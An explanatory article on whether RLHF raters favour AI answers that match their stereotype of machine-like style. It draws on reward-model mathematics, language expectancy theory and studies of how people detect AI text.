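# When human evaluators reward AI answers for sounding like an AI

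## The claim and how human judgements train a language model

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human judgement. A person, called a rater, reads two or more answers that a language model has written to the same prompt and marks the best one. Companies then use thousands of these choices, called preference data, to guide further training. Raters often cannot verify an answer, because the question is outside their expertise or because checking would take longer than they have, so they judge it by how it sounds. One suspicion is that raters have an idea of how a machine talks and trust an answer more when it fits that idea, whether or not the answer is correct.

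In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot whether a phone battery lasts longer if its owner runs it flat before every charge. One answer reads: "No. Running a phone battery flat wears it out faster. Just top it up whenever it suits you." The other reads: "Best practices for optimal battery longevity: (1) fully discharge the device before each charging cycle; (2) recharge to 100% without interruption. This process recalibrates the cell's memory."

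The plain answer is right. The list gives advice that made some sense for old nickel-cadmium cells but is bad for the lithium-ion cells in phones. However, the list has a machine-like style, meaning the wording and layout that people associate with AI, such as an impersonal tone, numbered points and words like "optimal". A rater who knows about batteries will pick the plain answer, but one who doesn't might well pick the list.

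### Who compares the answers, and under what conditions

Paid contractors do much of the work. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, described how hundreds of them read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers from ChatGPT. Some OpenAI projects include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The contractors know that a machine wrote the answers, so their expectations of machines could affect their ratings.

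The largest open dataset of human preference comparisons comes from Meta. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) paid 3,603 annotators in five countries between $28 and $90 an hour to choose their favourite of four candidate answers, and collected 233,319 comparisons. HH, an older dataset that they use as a benchmark, has 169,352 comparisons from only 115 annotators, or nearly 1,500 each, with a single annotator per prompt. One person's quirks can therefore have a large effect on the data.

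Some projects collect several judgements of each item. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five independent annotators per sample, kept the three judgements that agreed best, and discarded samples where even those three were far apart. This is a sensible defence against carelessness, but it doesn't remove a shared stereotype, because raters who all expect a machine to talk in numbered lists will agree with one another.

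Companies also collect choices from ordinary users by showing them two answers and asking which they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that nobody controls the quality of these choices. Quality control of paid evaluators is imperfect too. One contractor told Cox of choosing at random or deliberately choosing the worst answer, and employers have fired others for having an AI do the work.

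According to Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters most commonly compare two answers on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Five-point versions allow a tie, but some early projects used eight-point scales, which don't. Developers usually reduce the rating to a record of which answer was preferred. Some comparisons also include a note explaining the choice (44% do in Meta's dataset), but the standard training procedure doesn't use these notes.

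In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators making 100 judgements in each of two datasets spent an average of 56 to 57 seconds per judgement, with a median of 47 to 48, excluding idle pauses. Commercial raters sometimes get longer but have more to do. A Google rater told the Guardian, in a passage reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), that her time limit had shrunk from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. In 2023 the limit for some answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, was as low as three minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting that Popular Science cited in *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Google says, in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that its quality raters help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect the models.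 The Google accounts are therefore good evidence about working conditions but weaker evidence about what goes into training.

In a minute, an evaluator can notice a numbered list but probably can't look up lithium-ion chemistry. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several crowdworkers check the same answers for errors. Their agreement, on an index where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on whether the model had refused to answer and 0.64 on whether it had got a fact wrong, which suggests that refusals are easier to judge than factual errors.

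Raters do not always agree with themselves, either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgements three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the argument of Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that people often have no settled preference to report and construct one on the spot from cues. They also found, in two datasets, that the inconsistency is skewed in particular directions. This matters more than the amount of inconsistency, because a skew remains after thousands of comparisons have averaged out the random variation.

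### From choices to a score

Developers turn these choices into a training signal with a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The link between that number and a rater's choice is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer 1 has score $r_1$ and answer 2 has score $r_2$, then

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

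where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose the battery list scores 1.4 and the plain answer 1.0. The difference is 0.4, and the formula gives the list a 60% chance of winning. A difference of 2 would give it 88%. Only the difference counts: scores of 11.4 and 11.0 also give 60%.

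In training, the developers know the choices and want the scores, so they run the formula backwards. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and in outline it goes like this:

1. Start with a language model that can already follow instructions, have it write several answers to each prompt, and have raters choose between them.
2. Build the reward model, typically by taking a language model and replacing its usual output with a single number. For each comparison, compute the score of the chosen answer, $r_c$, and of the rejected one, $r_r$, and then the penalty $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$. The penalty is large when the rejected answer has the higher score. Adjust the reward model so as to bring the average penalty down.
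3. Let the language model write fresh answers, have the reward model score them, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. An extra term, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) includes in its statement of the objective, holds the language model close to where it started.

Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers to the battery question and 60 choose the list. In step 2, if the reward model scores both answers equally, its average penalty is 0.693. If it scores the list higher by 0.4, the penalty falls to 0.673. If it scores the list higher by 2, the penalty rises to 0.927, because the model is penalised heavily for the 40 raters who chose the plain answer. The penalty is lowest when the list leads by about 0.4, so the reward model learns to score the list, which is the wrong answer, higher by the margin that reproduces the raters'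 60–40 split.

This calculation takes no account of whether an answer is true. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in preference data is often not correct, only the one a rater preferred to the alternatives shown. Whatever influenced the 60 raters becomes part of the score that step 3 optimises. Training also risks exaggerating a slight preference.

Two things limit how much human judgements shape a model. RLHF is one of several training stages, and developers also train models directly on correctness in mathematics and other domains where a program can check the result. AI systems also now supply some of the preference data that once came only from humans. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown.

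### Three effects that look alike

One possibility is that the rater who picked the list has a general style bias, a preference for fluent, confident, long or tidy text regardless of who they think wrote it. This rater finds the list authoritative and easy to scan, and would have preferred it just as much on a leaflet from a phone shop.

A stereotype-match effect is narrower. It is the extra trust or preference an answer gets because it sounds the way the rater expects a machine to sound. This rater thinks of a chatbot as a talking reference manual. The list sounds like a manual and the plain answer sounds like a person chatting, so the list seems more likely to come from a machine that is working properly. If the same rater were told that two shop assistants wrote the answers, the list should lose some or all of its advantage.

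The source-label effect is a change in how people judge the same words when they are told that a machine or a person wrote them. If the plain answer appears once labelled "written by AI" and once labelled "written by a technician", the effect is any difference between the two ratings.

Experimenters can separate the effect of a label from the effect of the text by varying the two independently. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), researchers did this with the actual and stated sources of written advice, across 500 participants. Advice labelled as human scored 3.91 for overall quality, and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60. The actual source had the opposite effect on at least one measure, cognitive empathy, where advice written by a language model scored 4.17 against 3.50. Comparing only honestly labelled texts would have mixed the two effects. In *The human-authorship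 halo* (2025), participants who saw pairs of literary passages without labels chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time. Their choices shifted when labels were added, even with the neutral wording "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". In *Know Your Author* (2026), however, labels made no reliable difference to ratings of short fiction.

All of that research concerns labels, so it may not apply directly to preference data. In an ordinary comparison, both answers come from a machine and the rater knows it. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the choice depends on the difference between the two scores, so if this knowledge lowers both equally, it does not affect the choice. A pure source-label effect therefore cannot explain why raters prefer the list to the plain answer. The belief that a machine is speaking could explain this only if it helped one style more than the other, which is the stereotype-match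 effect.

### What would count as evidence

A rough formula helps here. Write the score that a rater implicitly gives an answer as

$$r = a\,c + (g + m\,e)\,z + \ell$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, $z$ is 1 if it has machine-like style and 0 if not, and $e$ is how strongly the rater expects that style from whoever they believe is writing. Then $a$ is the weight of correctness, $g$ is the general style bias, $m$ is the stereotype-match effect and $\ell$ is the source-label effect. Real raters are surely messier than this. But the formula shows what a study has to do in order to learn anything about $m$.

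A test of the claim has to vary style and correctness independently. The battery vote (60 to 40 for the wrong answer) could come from very different raters. Correctness might be worth 1.0 to them and machine-like style 1.4, in which case they often spot the error but style outweighs it. Or correctness might be worth 0.2 and style 0.6, in which case they barely notice the error. The difference is 0.4 in both cases, so the vote is the same. To tell the cases apart, the test also needs a wrong answer in plain words and a correct one in list form. When both answers are in plain words, the correct one should win 73% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second.

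Existing preference data rarely contain such matched versions. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from a widely used training set and found that when only one of two answers was in list form, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Raters may like lists, or the models that write lists may also write better answers. To separate these explanations, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to amplify one feature, such as list formatting or jargon, and then rewrite the result back. Both answers in the pair were therefore model rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or hesitant, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves, so that they could compare the errors people noticed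 with the errors that were there.

Neither design measures what the raters expected a machine to sound like. Without $e$, an experimenter can estimate a style's total effect on ratings but cannot split it into $g$ and $m$, and a general liking for tidy text will be mistaken for a stereotype about machines. The experiment therefore also needs to measure each rater's expectation before the rating begins, because a rater who has just chosen the list has a strong reason to report that a good AI produces lists. The prediction to test is that raters who expect machine-like style more strongly should favour it more strongly, at the same level of correctness. Asking the same raters what they like in human writing would also help, since people who expect lists from a chatbot may simply like lists.

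Ratings can also mislead because raters may be following instructions. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the instructions counted it as an error for a chatbot to give opinions or otherwise act like a person. The internal documents that Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT not to anthropomorphise itself, although one of the guides also specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". When a rater under such rules marks down a chatty answer, the rules may be the cause, so an experimenter who wants to measure the rater's own expectation has to ask about it before showing the rater the rules.

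## Language expectancy theory and what it predicts for a machine speaker

The idea that people judge a message by how they expect its speaker to talk predates chatbots. Two American communication researchers, Michael Burgoon and Gerald Miller, set out one version, language expectancy theory, in a 1985 chapter, *An Expectancy Interpretation of Language and Persuasion*. The theory is meant to explain why an argument persuades people in one wording but not in another. Its prediction differs from the claim that an AI answer gains trust by sounding the way raters expect a machine to sound, although it can seem to support that claim. An experiment on raters has to allow for the difference.

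### Expectations and the range of acceptable wording

Language expectancy theory holds that people learn from their culture how different speakers ought to talk. Their expectations depend on who is speaking, their relationship with the speaker and the occasion. Each speaker therefore has a range of acceptable wording, and wording outside it violates expectations. If the audience likes the wording better than what it expected, the violation is positive and the audience moves towards the speaker's position. If the audience likes it less, the violation is negative, and the audience keeps its position or moves further from the speaker's. A speaker with a poor reputation can positively violate expectations just by speaking properly, because the audience expected worse.

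Credible speakers can use a wider range of language. AURA Lab's *Language Expectancy Theory*, a university summary, gives the example of a respected physician who urges parents to vaccinate their children against "a dangerous, preventable disease". Parents accept forceful wording from a doctor, but the same words seem pushy from an unknown influencer, for whom a calmer version works better.

Much of the early research was about forceful, or "intense", language. *The Influence of Language Intensity and Gender on Attitude Change and Credibility* (Stewart, 1987), a thesis that Miller supervised, describes how Burgoon built on experiments with frightening and opinionated messages, in which credible speakers did better with strong wording. In 1975, Burgoon reported that credible speakers were more persuasive with intense language, and less credible speakers with mild language.

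The full theory has 17 propositions. The first six cover expectations, violations and credibility. Another six deal with anxious audiences, who respond better to mild language, and with speakers under stress, who use milder language. The remaining five concern audiences warned of an attempt to persuade them, and the order of messages. If a first message beats expectations, the next one becomes more persuasive. In a long conversation with a chatbot, one pleasantly surprising answer might therefore make later answers more persuasive.

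The evidence on credibility is weaker than AURA Lab's summary suggests. Hamilton (1987), in *The Mediated Impact of Language Intensity on Attitude Change*, a dissertation that Miller also supervised, re-examined the experiment by Burgoon and two colleagues. On their main measure of attitude, a speaker's credibility did not significantly affect how well intense language worked. The predicted pattern appeared only on a less common measure, the range of positions that people were willing to accept. Hamilton then ran his own experiment, with 287 usable questionnaires, using two versions of an article about the legal sale of heroin to addicts. About one word in four differed between them, such as "alarming" in one and "unexpected" in the other. The predicted pattern appeared for male authors but not for female ones, which he attributed to sampling error. Stewart found that intensity was mostly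 unrelated to both persuasion and credibility.

Hamilton's data fit a simpler explanation that doesn't involve expectations about the speaker. Readers who perceived the wording as more intense found the article more coherent, which made its author seem more competent, and this made the article more persuasive. This is an example of general style bias, which could also explain any finding that people trust one style of AI answer more than another.

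### Meeting an expectation and beating it

Lew and Walther (2022), in *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*, give the order of outcomes that theories of this kind predict. Good behaviour that nobody expected does best. Next come good behaviour that people expected, bad behaviour that they expected and, in last place, bad behaviour that surprised them. A simple formula reproduces this order. Let $v$ be how favourable the audience finds the wording, and $E$ how favourable it expected the wording to be. Then

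$$\text{evaluation} = v + k\,(v - E)$$

where $k$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the audience reacts to surprise. When wording meets the expectation, $v$ equals $E$ and the second term is zero. The speaker then gets credit for the wording itself and nothing extra for having matched the expectation. Matching avoids the penalty for a negative violation, but any bonus comes from doing better than expected.

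The rival idea is that wording gets a separate bonus for matching expectations. The table below compares the two ideas, with $v$ and $E$ set to 1 for favourable wording and −1 for unfavourable, $k$ to 0.5, and the matching bonus to 1.

| Wording | If exceeding brings trust | If matching brings trust |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, unexpected | 2 | 1 |
| Favourable, expected | 1 | 2 |
| Unfavourable, expected | −1 | 0 |
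| Unfavourable, unexpected | −2 | −1 |

Both ideas predict that people respond worst to an unpleasant surprise, so a study showing that people distrust a strangely rude chatbot cannot distinguish between them. They differ on what people respond to best. To test which is right, an experimenter needs wording that people like but did not expect from a machine.

Applied research often blurs the distinction between meeting expectations and exceeding them. AURA Lab says that both kinds of message persuade people. *The Impact of AI Guide Language Strategies on Museum Visitor Experience* cites advice that digital humans should speak energetically because consumers expect it. Some evidence supports meeting expectations. Lew and Walther cite a 2011 study in which people rated robots more highly if they were told at the start what to expect and the robot then behaved that way. Setting expectations made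 no difference to how they rated humans.

In preference data, a rater brings the same expectation to both answers, so $E$ cancels out, much as a pure source-label effect does, and the two evaluations differ by $(1 + k)(v_1 - v_2)$. A reaction to surprise can therefore widen the gap between the answers but can't change which one wins. A bonus for matching the expectation can change the winner, because it may go to only one answer.

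However, the theory also allows $v$ to depend on the speaker. A rater may enjoy a chatty answer from a friend but find it improper from a machine. The battery list could then beat the plain answer without earning a bonus, because raters penalize the plain answer. Preference data can't distinguish a penalty on one answer from a bonus for the other. Rating trust in each answer separately, with the same texts attributed to a person and to a machine, would be more informative.

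Expectancy violations theory has a similar name but comes from a different Burgoon. Judee Burgoon developed it from the late 1970s, starting with how people react when someone stands closer to them than they expected. An important factor in the theory is "reward valence", meaning how much the other person seems to have to offer. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* explains that people may interpret an ambiguous violation more favourably if it comes from someone who seems competent or attractive. Language expectancy theory covers only language and persuasion, and it has no such term, though a speaker's credibility plays a similar role.

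Judee Burgoon and colleagues tested her theory with a machine partner in 2016. According to *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), they found that unexpected bad behaviour was no worse than bad behaviour people had expected. If that holds generally, people penalise a machine for bad behaviour even when they expected it. Burgoon and colleagues recommended designing machines to produce positive violations.

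### Predictions for four kinds of AI answer

Suppose an AI's answer is impersonal and precise, and readers expected this, perhaps because of the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut that machines perform better than people. If matching expectations brings trust, readers will rate the answer higher for sounding as they expected. Under language expectancy theory, they will give it credit only for how much they value precision. If the same text carries a person's name, the bonus for sounding like a machine should disappear. But if readers expect less precision from a person, language expectancy theory predicts that they will rate the text higher under the person's name because its precision pleasantly surprises them.

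If trust depends on matching expectations, an unexpectedly warm AI should lose trust. Language expectancy theory allows either result, depending on whether readers find warmth an improvement or out of place in a machine. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), people tried to find an embassy on a map with help from either a friendly chatbot or a direct one. Those who used the friendly chatbot were more satisfied with the communication and succeeded more often, which looks like a positive violation of expectations. But the friendly chatbot also repeated its instructions when users seemed confused, which could have helped them whatever they expected. People who got written instructions and no chatbot did best.

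The effect of hesitation is harder to predict. If readers expect a machine to be certain, "possibly" is a negative violation, and both ideas predict a loss of trust. But under the theory, speakers with low credibility do better with mild language, so a reader who distrusts chatbots might prefer a hesitant one and find a confident one presumptuous. For a chatbot that readers trust, the theory's predictions conflict. A trusted speaker has a wide range of acceptable wording, which should include expressions of doubt, yet Hamilton took the early version of the theory to imply that an audience would think less of a credible speaker who used mild language. A rater who behaves as that version predicts would mark down a trusted AI for honestly admitting uncertainty.

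Language expectancy theory predicts that an AI gains the most when it beats a low expectation. Someone who expects a canned reply is pleasantly surprised by one that addresses the details of the question. Matching predicts no bonus here, because the reply is not what the person expected. Since the gain depends on surprise rather than correctness, a mediocre answer from a chatbot with a bad reputation could receive more trust than it deserves. The same answer should receive less trust as people come to expect more of chatbots.

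### Two tests with chatbots

To test the prediction about low expectations, Lew and Walther first asked 97 people to rate, from 1 to 7, what they expected from a salesperson and from a chatbot in an online shop. People expected chatbots to give customers less individual attention than salespeople (4.26 against 5.76) and to rely more on scripted replies. Both differences were large, at nearly 0.9 standard deviations. People also expected chatbots to reply faster, but the difference was smaller (5.63 against 5.17, or 0.33 standard deviations).

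In the main experiment, 258 other people watched a simulated chat between a customer and "Ro", who worked for an online shoe shop. The experimenters varied three things independently, which gave eight versions:

- They introduced Ro as either an employee or a chatbot.
- Ro replied after either 8 or 40 seconds.
- Ro either took up what the customer had said or gave more general replies. When the customer had moved to Singapore and wanted a size 10E, the responsive Ro mentioned Singapore and the 10E, while the less responsive Ro could not see the stock "for every region".

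Whether Ro was a chatbot or an employee made no significant difference to ratings of competence, trustworthiness or goodwill, either alone or in combination with Ro's behaviour. If exceeding expectations brought trust, a responsive chatbot should have seemed more credible than an equally responsive employee, and a slow chatbot less credible than an equally slow employee. Ro's behaviour did affect the ratings. Trustworthiness averaged 5.73 out of 7 when Ro was both fast and responsive, compared with 4.54 to 4.86 in the other conditions. The effect of combining speed with responsiveness was modest, with a partial eta squared (roughly, the share of the remaining variation in ratings that an effect accounts for) between 0.026 and 0.039 on the three measures of credibility. People did find the employee more likeable than the chatbot, at 4.06 against 3.30, with a partial eta squared of 0.070.

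These results also fit poorly with the matching idea. People expected chatbots to give general replies, so a chatbot that did so should have seemed more credible than an employee who gave the same replies, but it did not. People apparently judged both by the quality of the service, using much the same standard.

There are several reasons not to treat this as a refutation. Lew and Walther measured expectations only in the first group, so the people in the main experiment may not have shared them. Eight seconds may be slow for a chatbot, in which case even the "fast" chatbot fell short of expectations. Viewers also rated the two versions fairly close in responsiveness, at 4.96 and 4.42 on a seven-point scale. Lew and Walther doubt that the sample was too small, because it was large enough to reveal the combined effect of speed and responsiveness, but it could still have missed a smaller effect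 of violating expectations.

In *Elaborate or Succinct?*, Fan, Yue and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the theory. In three experiments in China, people read a customer-service chat in which a chatbot called Little Smart used either elaborate or succinct language, and then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Succinct | Elaborate | Effect size (eta squared) |
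|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing shop | 230 | 5.79 | 6.10 | 0.060 |
| Clothing shop, students | 200 | 5.19 | 5.53 | 0.039 |
| Health examination centre | 344 | 5.67 | 5.87 | 0.015 |

Style accounted for between 1.5% and 6% of the variation in satisfaction. In the second experiment, people also found the elaborate chatbot warmer, and that warmth statistically explained part of its advantage. Fan and colleagues argue that succinct language meets customers' basic expectations, while elaborate language exceeds them.

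However, the experiments did not measure those expectations beforehand. One of the three satisfaction questions asked whether the service "met my expectations", but people answered it after reading the chat, so it is part of the outcome and cannot show what they expected. There was also no version in which a person wrote the replies, so the results could reflect a general liking for fuller service messages. The elaborate replies contained more help as well. When an item was out of stock, the succinct Little Smart told the customer to stay tuned, while the elaborate one recommended watching the product page for updates. Satisfaction is also different from accuracy, and the experiments did not test whether people could spot a wrong answer.

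The third experiment shows how easily the theory can accommodate different findings. Before reading the chat, participants answered questions about whether they look for care or for a fair exchange in relationships. Those who leaned towards care preferred elaborate replies, and those who leaned towards exchange preferred succinct ones. Fan and colleagues explain this by saying that each group wants a chatbot to follow the group's own norms. This explanation relies on replies matching expectations, whereas their explanation of the overall preference for elaborate replies relied on replies exceeding them. Both might be true, but the data can't show which one accounts for the preferences.

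### Identifying a violation independently of its effect

The main objection to the theory is that this flexibility can make it circular. If a warm chatbot gains trust, a supporter of the theory can call its warmth a positive violation, and if it loses trust, a negative one. The theory would then fit any result, so it could not predict which one to expect.

Hamilton made an early version of this objection about two experiments by Burgoon and colleagues. The speaker was supposed to have violated a norm in three of the 12 combined conditions, but people moved towards the speaker's position in all 12. The data also didn't show that people thought less of the supposed violators. Hamilton asked what reason there was, then, to believe that any violation had occurred.

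The natural reply is to measure expectations first. Lew and Walther's survey shows that this is feasible, and their experiment was able to contradict their prediction because they had committed to it beforehand. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) also measured what people expect when they ask an AI and a person the same question, and found a significant difference. Another option is to create the expectation, as Judee Burgoon and Le Poire did in *Effects of Communication Expectancies, Actual Communication, and Expectancy Disconfirmation* by leading people to expect good or bad things of a partner before the two interacted.

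We can know that people do not expect warmth from a chatbot without knowing whether they would welcome it. The word "expect" is also ambiguous, since someone who expects a chatbot to reply promptly may be making a forecast or stating a demand. An experimenter should therefore ask raters separately how they think a chatbot will answer and how they would like it to answer. A style that raters do not foresee is a candidate for a positive violation if they would like it and for a negative violation if they would not.

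Lew and Walther avoided questioning participants in their main experiment because the questions might have made participants too conscious of whether they were watching a person or a machine. Asking raters a few days earlier would reduce this risk. Creating expectations would avoid the questions altogether, and randomly assigning who is led to expect what would also separate the effect of an expectation from everything else that distinguishes people who hold it.

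## What people expect a machine to sound like, and what they credit it with

People have beliefs about how well machines perform, such as whether they are accurate or fair, and separate beliefs about how machines write. Anyone measuring raters' expectations of a chatbot has to decide which to ask about. A rater could expect numbered lists from a chatbot without thinking that the lists make it reliable. A machine-like style would earn extra trust only if the rater took it as a sign that the answer had the strengths they expect of machines.

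### The machine heuristic

Beliefs about performance are the easier kind to measure. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) built a questionnaire to measure how strongly someone holds the machine heuristic. They based its items on their analysis of what the concept should cover and on 270 people's answers to open-ended questions. They then gave the items to 448 people in a closed survey and used exploratory factor analysis to find groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. Finally, they surveyed another 411 people to check that the same grouping fitted new answers. The finished scale has seven items.

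Yang and Sundar also found six groups of labels that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. They treat these as "formative" indicators, meaning that the labels make up the belief about machines rather than result from it. The labels therefore don't have to rise and fall together the way effects of a single belief should, so someone can think that machines are both expert and rigid.

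"Rigid" and "superfluous" are unflattering, and "complex" could be praise or a complaint. A machine-like answer may therefore remind a rater of what machines do badly as well as what they do well. Someone asking how to charge a phone may not mind a rigid answer, but someone who wants help with a letter of condolence probably will.

However, none of the six labels describes wording, so the scale can show which raters think highly of machines but not whether they expect a good machine to write in lists. An experimenter would need to measure both opinions of machines and expectations about their style, then check whether raters with a high opinion and a strong expectation give machine-like answers the most extra credit.

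### Recognising machine text

Most of the evidence about how people think machines write comes from experiments in which they try to spot AI text. Some of the earliest used no AI text. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, took profiles that Airbnb hosts had written themselves and told participants that an AI had written some of them. People largely agreed on which ones looked artificial, so they shared a stereotype of machine writing years before most of them had used a chatbot. The researchers picked 15 profiles that one group had found AI-like and 15 it had found human-like, and a new group gave the AI-like ones higher scores for seeming artificial (3.56 against 2.77 on a six-point scale). Participants took a colloquial style and personal details as signs of a human author, and one associated AI with "lists of irrelevant information".

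*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) tested how accurate such ideas were, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Across six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and holiday-letting sites, and judged which ones came from an AI. In the three main experiments they were right only 50% to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Accuracy was little better when people had a financial incentive (51.6%) or received immediate feedback (51.2%).

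Readers' guesses still agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce, so readers shared some of their mistakes. The table shows three features that made readers suspect an AI and how well each feature actually indicated one.

| Feature of the text | Change in the odds that readers thought it was AI | Change in the odds that it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23% |
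| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |

Readers correctly treated nonsense and repetition as signs of AI but gave them too little weight, and they took grammar as evidence for the wrong source. They also associated long words with AI, although people had written most of the texts that contained them. First-person speech and family topics struck readers as human, but neither had any significant connection with who wrote the text. The researchers then used these judgements to select AI texts that they expected to look human. Readers judged 65.7% of the selected texts to be human, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written.

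By 2026, people had much more experience of AI writing, but they did not agree on what it looks like. For *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed 74 high school and university students in Vermont. More than 90% said they could at least sometimes tell when an AI had written something. Some took "flowery language" as a sign of AI, while others looked for "bland" writing. Errors made some students suspicious, as did a lack of errors for others. One student described AI grammar as both extremely formal and full of mistakes.

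Morgenstern and colleagues also collected 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had flagged a page as AI-generated, about half of them with a stated reason. The students most consistently associated AI with neutrality and a lack of emotion, while the editors associated it with the opposite, such as a promotional tone or too much enthusiasm. Morgenstern and colleagues attribute the difference to context. Friends expect each other to have feelings and opinions, and an encyclopedia is supposed to have neither, so in each setting people suspect an AI when the writing seems out of place.

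This research describes why people suspected an AI but doesn't test whether they were right. The student sample is small, and three editors placed about 70% of the Wikipedia flags. But if context explains these suspicions, raters won't have one fixed idea of machine-like style. They might expect a list when a user asks for instructions but find the same list bizarre when a user asks for sympathy.

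*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) gives a mixed picture of how well people can recognize AI writing. Tabach had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available, and warned 12 of them that an AI detector would scan the result. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges read one piece by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one they thought a human had written. The judges did not know that every writer had access to the chatbot. They picked the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, even though the two groups' texts were similar on measures such as sentence length, contractions and use of "I".

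Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something the measurements did not capture. That may be right, but one of the warned writers never used the chatbot, and judges chose this person's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the overall figure falls to 52%. The significance test also treats all 1,999 choices as independent, although the judges compared the same 41 pieces repeatedly. The experiment is better evidence that people can sometimes recognise text written without AI than that they can detect subtle differences in how writers use it.

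Paid raters might be better than the public at spotting AI text, since they read AI answers all day. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, which reported that people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing are accurate detectors. But technical expertise isn't enough. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research paper abstracts to 69 readers with a background in machine learning. Each abstract was written by a person, written by a language model, or written by a person and edited by a model. The readers were confident that they could tell these apart, but they could not do so reliably. Their beliefs about who had written an abstract were still related to how clear and credible they found it, and they tended to prefer abstracts that they attributed to people. The belief may have changed the rating, or readers who liked an abstract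 may have concluded that a person wrote it.

### Whether a changing stereotype can skew ratings

Some parts of the stereotype seem to have changed a lot in a few years. In the 2023 experiments, people took warm language as a sign of a human author, but the students in 2026 described AI writing as "overly nice" and "weirdly friendly". They also mentioned em dashes, which were not among the main cues in the earlier research. Impersonality looks like the most durable part of the stereotype. Participants in 2019 complained that supposedly AI-written profiles lacked emotion, and both the 2023 participants and the 2026 students associated an impersonal style with AI. The three studies asked different people about different kinds of text, so they can't show exactly how fast the stereotype is changing.

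Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of Wikipedia editors' reasons that named a feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%, while the share that pointed to an outside authority, such as a community noticeboard, rose above 80%. The editors may have stopped explaining to one another how AI sounds, rather than changed their minds about it. Their stereotype of AI writing kept gaining new features, but they increasingly relied on a small core of them.

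A stereotype can affect preference data even if it doesn't last for years, as long as it is common among raters while a company is collecting their choices. Disagreement among raters during that time does more to limit this effect. In a hypothetical case, some raters expect a formal chatbot and add 0.4 to the score of a formal answer, while others expect a chatty one and subtract 0.4. If the answers are otherwise equal, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the formal answer a 60% chance of winning with the first group and a 40% chance with the second. If the groups are the same size, the formal answer wins half of all comparisons, as it would if nobody had a stereotype. If 60% of raters expect formality, it wins 52%.

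If raters disagree about what sounds like a machine, a strong effect on individual raters can produce a weak effect on the dataset, and a researcher who looks only at the totals could miss it. The 2023 experiments suggest that agreement is low. Readers scored 0.07 on an index where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Raters who work for the same company may agree more, because they read similar answers and follow the same guidelines.

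The effect could also differ between datasets. An expectation of impersonal language might have a similar influence in 2023 and 2026, but an expectation about friendliness could help an answer in one dataset and hurt it in the other. Pooling the datasets would then make the effect of friendliness look smaller than it was in either. This is a reason to measure raters' expectations in the same months as their choices, rather than borrow a list of machine-like features from older research.

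It is also unclear whether sounding like a machine is an advantage. Most of the students' descriptions were complaints, but the students were describing how they catch people using AI. A trait that reveals AI use in a text message may be welcome in a chatbot's answer.

### The same words under a different name

Experiments with labels avoid the problem of deciding what sounds like a machine, because only the named source changes.

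The machine label helped in one well-known case, a 2019 experiment by Jinyoung Kim and Sundar, who later helped develop the machine heuristic scale. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* describes how 160 people used a chat agent, either human or machine, to find and buy a plane ticket. The agent then asked for their credit card details. People who believed in the machine heuristic were more willing to give them to the machine than to the human. For the others, the type of agent made no difference. Sundar's explanation is that people think machines don't gossip or have designs on their private information.

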